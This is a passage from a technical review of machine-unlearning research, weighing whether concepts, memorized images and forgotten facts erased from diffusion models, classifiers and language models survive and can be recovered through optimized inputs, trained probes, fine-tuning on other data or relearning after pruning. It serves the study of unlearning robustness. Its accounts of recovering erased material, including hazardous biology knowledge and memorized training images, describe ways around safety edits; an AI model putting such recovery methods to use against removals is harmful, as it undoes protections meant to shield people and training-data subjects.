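| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 62.1 | 75.0 |

The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. In the added-noise column, the noise makes the generator stray from its usual path, and the researchers keep the best of 24 attempts, which raises the scores. In the next column, the original model performs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps.

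UCE and ESD fit the avoidance account and gradient ascent fits the destruction account, while the other methods are harder to classify. No search brought the removed concept back in the STEREO model, but it still completed a fifth of the pictures that the original model had begun. Most tests also failed on the task-vector model, but it could still fill in a recognizable *Starry Night* when part of the painting was missing.

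The tests with partial pictures are the hardest to interpret. After ten steps, the original model may have already drawn a church's outline, which a generator that had never learned about churches might be able to finish. Lu and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared the erased models only with the unedited one. When they covered part of a picture, every method scored between 62% and 69%, compared with 78% for the unedited model. But the classifier was given the whole picture, so the part that had never been covered may have raised these scores.

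All seven methods started from the same model and the same concepts, so the representations were identical before the edits. Yet optimized word vectors brought the concept back in 0.6% to 71.2% of pictures, depending on the method. The way a model represents a concept therefore can't determine on its own whether a removal lasts. The two versions of ESD are the clearest example, because they differ mainly in which weights they change. Changing weights beyond cross-attention halved the recovery rate and lowered the score on other concepts by less than a point.

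Across the seven methods, those that kept more of the other concepts also tended to allow more recovery of the erased one through optimized word vectors (rank correlation 0.93). Some models may resist recovery because they draw everything worse. That can't fully explain the result for gradient ascent, which still produced other concepts about half the time but the erased one almost never. Lu and colleagues don't report styles and objects separately, so their results don't show which is more likely to return.

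### Memorized images and a handful of neurons

The sharpest dispute about localization is over images that a generator has memorized. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given their captions. A single image is a much narrower target for removal than a style or an object, and researchers can compare the output with the original.

*Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek et al., 2024) traced memorized training images to individual neurons in the cross-attention value layers. Its method, NeMo, selects neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorized caption. It switches them all off, then turns them back on one at a time and discards any that make no difference. For images that the model copied exactly, a median of four neurons remained, and for 28 captions there was only one. Switching off these neurons lowered a measure of similarity to the training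 image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80.

The researchers note that these neurons trigger the copying while other parts of the network carry it out, so it is less concentrated than it looks. Two of the neurons were involved in 17% of the exactly copied images, so those two can't each hold just one picture.

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, used the pruning technique Wanda to examine the feed-forward layers. They found that less than 1% of the weights in those layers stood out for memorized captions, and that these weights were largely the same across different groups of captions. They set those weights to zero and reported that the pruned model resisted attempts to extract training images.

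In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested both methods with optimized inputs. They counted an image as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts came close enough to the original. Several of the researchers had also worked on NeMo.

| Images and treatment | Original caption | Optimized input |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
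| Never memorized | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a control for the possibility that a strong search puts the answer into the input. With the same amount of searching, the model produced images somewhat similar to ones it had never memorized, but never close enough to count as recovered. Getting it to reliably reproduce such an image took more than ten times as much searching. The pruned models must therefore have kept a great deal of information about the memorized images. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, optimized inputs recovered 100% of the memorized images after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

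### Whether scattered triggers mean scattered storage

Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude from three results that memorization isn't local. First, they searched for inputs that produce one memorized image, starting from 100 random points, and all 100 searches succeeded. The inputs they found were even more spread out than the starting points. Second, the activations from these inputs differed from each other about as much as the activations from captions of different memorized images. Third, the pruning methods selected different weights when given different inputs for the same image. For Wanda, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo seemed more consistent, but partly because a layer with no selected neurons counted as perfect agreement.

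These signs are weaker evidence than the recovery itself. Scattered inputs don't imply that the concept is stored in many places, since a hundred different search terms can retrieve the same file from one place on a disk. The second sign partly follows from the first, because a value layer multiplies the prompt's vectors by a matrix, so very different inputs will usually give very different activations there. The researchers found similar variation throughout the denoiser, but measured it at the first denoising step, before the picture had taken shape. The third sign follows from the second, since both pruning methods choose weights by looking at activations.

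The results therefore fit another explanation, that the image is stored in a fairly small part of the network that the pruning methods didn't target. NeMo's own qualification also fits this explanation. If the pruned neurons only trigger the copying, an input that reaches the stored image without them will still make the model reproduce it.

Repeatedly running NeMo on newly found inputs, and removing more neurons each time, still left the images recoverable. Raising Wanda's pruning from 1% to 10% of the weights did remove them, but it substantially damaged the generator. This suggests that the memorized images are spread across many weights and share those weights with much else that the model draws.

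Their best remedy was to fine-tune the whole model. At each stage, they searched for inputs that brought back a memorized image and trained the model to produce similar but different pictures from those inputs. Afterwards, the search recovered only 2% of the images, and overall picture quality improved slightly. The same search recovered 39% after SISS, an existing method for unlearning single images, and 98% after ESD, which is designed to remove whole concepts rather than single images.

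This success doesn't prove that storage was distributed, because the new method differed from the others both in being able to change every weight and in training on many triggers for each image instead of one caption. The method failed when Kowalczuk and colleagues tried it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, but LoRA limits how each weight matrix can change while still allowing changes to many layers. A better comparison would train on the same triggers while changing only a few layers. The researchers also tested the fine-tuned model with the same kind of search they had trained it to resist, so checking whether further training brings the images back would be a more independent test.

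### What probes find in unlearned classifiers

Probes can show whether an edit has changed a model's internal activations or only how the model uses them. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget whole classes, such as airplanes. They then froze the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on all the classes, including the forgotten ones.

The models unlearned with five of the methods labelled fewer than 15% of the forgotten pictures correctly, and usually almost none. With the new last layer, they labelled far more correctly. The table gives the new layer's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in percent, for three datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes.

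| Classes forgotten | Original model | Model never trained on them | Five unlearned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 67.1 to 92.6 |
| 3 of 10 | 94.0 | 67.3 | 70.6 to 90.3 |
| 1 of 100 | 75.0 | 85.2 | 67.2 to 79.0 |
| 10 of 100 | 75.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 to 72.7 |
| 1 of 200 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 55.6 to 61.2 |
| 20 of 200 | 66.1 | 30.4 | 54.7 to 61.1 |

The other scores need to be compared with the third column, because a model that has never seen an airplane still learns features such as wings, sky and metal from other pictures, and a new last layer can use them to pick out airplanes. A high probe score is therefore weak evidence that a class survived unlearning. For one class of 100, the control scored higher than every unlearned model. The clearest evidence of retained information is in the last row, where the unlearned models scored at least 24 points higher than the control.

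Gao and colleagues also identified what the unlearning had changed. The last layer gives each class a score by taking the dot product of the picture's features with that class's weight vector. In a well-trained classifier, this vector points toward the class's average features, μ. After unlearning, the vectors for the retained classes still lined up with their averages, but the vector for the forgotten class had turned away. They proved that under idealized conditions, with the features held fixed, training to raise the loss on a class gives it the weight vector

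w = −(1 − γ)μ

where γ is between 0 and 1. The vector points directly away from the class it used to detect, so its pictures get a negative score even though their features haven't changed.

To confirm this, they ran the same methods on the last layer alone. For one class of 10, relabelling its pictures at random brought accuracy on that class to zero whether training could change the whole network or only the last layer. Accuracy on the other classes was 92.9% when the whole network could change and 93.4% when only the last layer could. Testing only the outputs can't distinguish these two models, though the one with only its last layer changed has exactly the same features as the original.

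The full versions of these methods could change every layer but still relied mostly on changes to the last one. An edit can therefore be shallow even if a developer lets it change the whole model. Training stops once the loss is low, and rotating one vector is an easy way to lower it. Training the small autoencoder led to a similar adjustment, in which a bias silenced a feature.

Gao and colleagues then blocked this shortcut by fixing each class's weight vector to its average features. With a method called UNSIR, the probe's accuracy on one of the 10 classes fell from 85.3% to 31.2%, with no loss of accuracy on the other classes. But forgetting also became harder, and the model itself now recognized 12.9% of the forgotten pictures with UNSIR and 80.7% with random relabelling. The original network was the same in each case, so how deeply the class was removed depended on which changes the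 training allowed.

### What probes find in unlearned language models

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, ran a similar test on language models. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a separate output layer to write answers from that layer's activations, using 80% of the forget set for training and the rest for testing. In one example, three unlearned models gave the wrong year for an event reported in the news, but output layers trained on an earlier layer of each model gave the right year. The pattern was similar for invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology.

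Most of the tested methods train on the model's answers and let training determine which layers change. RMU instead scrambles the activations at chosen layers. Earlier tests with linear probes suggested that RMU worked well throughout the network, but the trained output layers recovered substantial information after RMU too. Editing inside the network therefore doesn't guarantee that the information is gone from the activations.

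The study's new output layers learned from hundreds of forgotten answers, and some of what they learned could have helped with the held-out questions, as happened in Feng and colleagues' test with invented authors. The study has no control like Gao and colleagues' that runs the same procedure on a model that never learned the material, so it isn't clear how much the unlearned models had retained.

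Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that a model's output can hide information that remains in its activations. The softmax that turns word scores into probabilities ignores any amount added equally to every score. If moving the activations along some direction raises all the scores by 3, the output doesn't change. For a secret *S*, a context *C* and the next word *Z*, they showed that

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

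Here μ is the average position along the direction for each value of the secret, and ε measures how unevenly the word scores change as the activations move along that direction. If ε is zero, the output contains no information about the secret, however clearly the activations encode it. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that unlearning usually works this way.

Briefly retraining the unlearned models on part of the forget set raised their scores for continuing news articles word for word. The score went from 0.3 to 41.5 for the model unlearned with NPO and from 13.9 to 78.9 for the one unlearned with SimNPO, compared with 56.3 for the original model. Since the SimNPO model scored well above the original, the retraining must have taught it some of the text, and the NPO model's recovery may be partly new learning too.

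The researchers' own method, PARS, penalizes the model whenever an output layer trained on its inner layers can recover the forgotten material. On news articles, its score after retraining was 26.8, the lowest of the six methods. On invented authors, PARS began with less leakage than NPO (13.0 against 18.6), but the advantage disappeared after retraining, when both reached 20.4. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower their J-Access scores, recovery became worse.

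### Return after training on other pictures

Training on different material is a better test. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on other concepts of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. The table shows how often, in percent, the models produced the erased concepts before and after this training. The objects in the table are cars, ships and birds.

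| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

Pictures of other people can't teach a model what Jennifer Aniston looks like, so the models must have kept that information. In some cases, recovery took very little training. Ten celebrities erased with MACE began to return after 20 training steps. Some models also drew erased objects when prompted for something else, such as a car in response to "airplane".

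UCE did best here, although it did worst against the optimized word vectors in Lu and colleagues' tests. Both results involved objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the kind of concept doesn't explain the difference. UCE's design may explain it, because the edit makes a name such as "Jennifer Aniston" act like a general term such as "a celebrity". Training on other celebrities doesn't push the model to restore the link to that name. But the denoiser can still draw the face, and an optimized input can make it do so without the name. A shallow edit can therefore survive ordinary training, and surviving one kind of test is weak evidence of surviving another.

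When Suriyakumar and colleagues applied ESD to the entire denoiser instead of only the cross-attention layers, the removal became only slightly more resistant to further training. Lu and colleagues had found that the same expansion made it much more resistant to optimized inputs. As with the classifiers, training may leave the concept in the deeper layers even when it can change them.

The researchers blame the return on overlap between the erased concept and the new training material, and offer a proof for a simplified, linear denoiser. Let C be the set of directions from which unlearning has removed the concept. They show that the part of the training gradient that lies in C has length at least

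2√(1 − α) · √γ

where α falls as the amount of noise in the picture rises, and γ measures overlap with the new material. But this model is simple enough to calculate the length exactly. It is 2√(1 − α) times the square root of the number of dimensions in C, whatever pictures the developer trains on. The gradient is there because a denoiser has to remove noise in every direction, so it would appear even without any overlap. Overlap may still matter in real generators, but neither the proof nor the experiments, which didn't measure it, show that it does.

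More recent evidence from language models supports the same conclusion as the celebrity experiment. In *LACUNA*, unlearned models leaked personal details after they were trained on other people's details.

### Regrowth after pruning

Language models can also recover from much larger deletions. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied small models trained to label the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked every neuron by how differently it responded to place names and deleted the top half. In DistilBERT, a compact language model, the overall labelling score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it recovered to 0.915.

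When the concept came back, neurons in earlier layers took over much of the response to place names. Many of these neurons had responded to related concepts before the pruning, and they kept some of their old roles, so the new representation overlapped more with other concepts than the old one had.

Deleting half of a model's neurons is a large edit, but Lo and colleagues then retrained the models on the original labelling task, which includes place names. The recovery therefore shows that a model with the right surrounding knowledge can relearn a concept quickly, not that the knowledge had survived. Results for a second model, DistilGPT2, also raise doubts about the ranking, because the neurons that responded most to place names weren't the ones that mattered most to its performance. Deleting the top-ranked neurons lowered its score from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number at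 random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

### Distributed storage or shallow edits

Shallow edits are the better-supported explanation for most of these failures. How easily the same concepts could be recovered from the same generator depended on the removal method, and the classifiers kept their features because training could succeed by rotating one vector. The memorized images are the strongest evidence for distributed storage, because they survived the removal of the weights that seemed responsible for them. Even there, the pruned weights may only have triggered something stored elsewhere.

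Both explanations can also be true, because distributed storage could cause failures indirectly. Removing a concept that a model stores in many places takes more training and does more damage, which makes a shallow solution more likely.

Researchers would have to vary the storage and the edit independently to tell whether a removed subject returns because the edit was shallow or because the knowledge was distributed. Gradient masking can produce two models that perform equally well on a subject, one with the knowledge confined to a few weights and one with it spread out. Researchers could apply the same unlearning method to both, match them for how well they suppress the subject, and then train them on unrelated material. The subject should return in both models if shallow edits are the cause, but mainly in the model with distributed knowledge if storage is the cause.

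The other half of the experiment would keep the storage fixed and vary the depth of the edit. For the memorized images, the same collection of triggers would be used to train a few selected layers, an equal number of random layers, and the whole model. If training the selected layers worked as well as training the whole model, and training the random layers failed, Kowalczuk and colleagues' success would be due more to the variety of triggers than to changing every weight. Each version would also need a control model that had never learned the material, because the classifier results show how much a probe can recover even from such a model.
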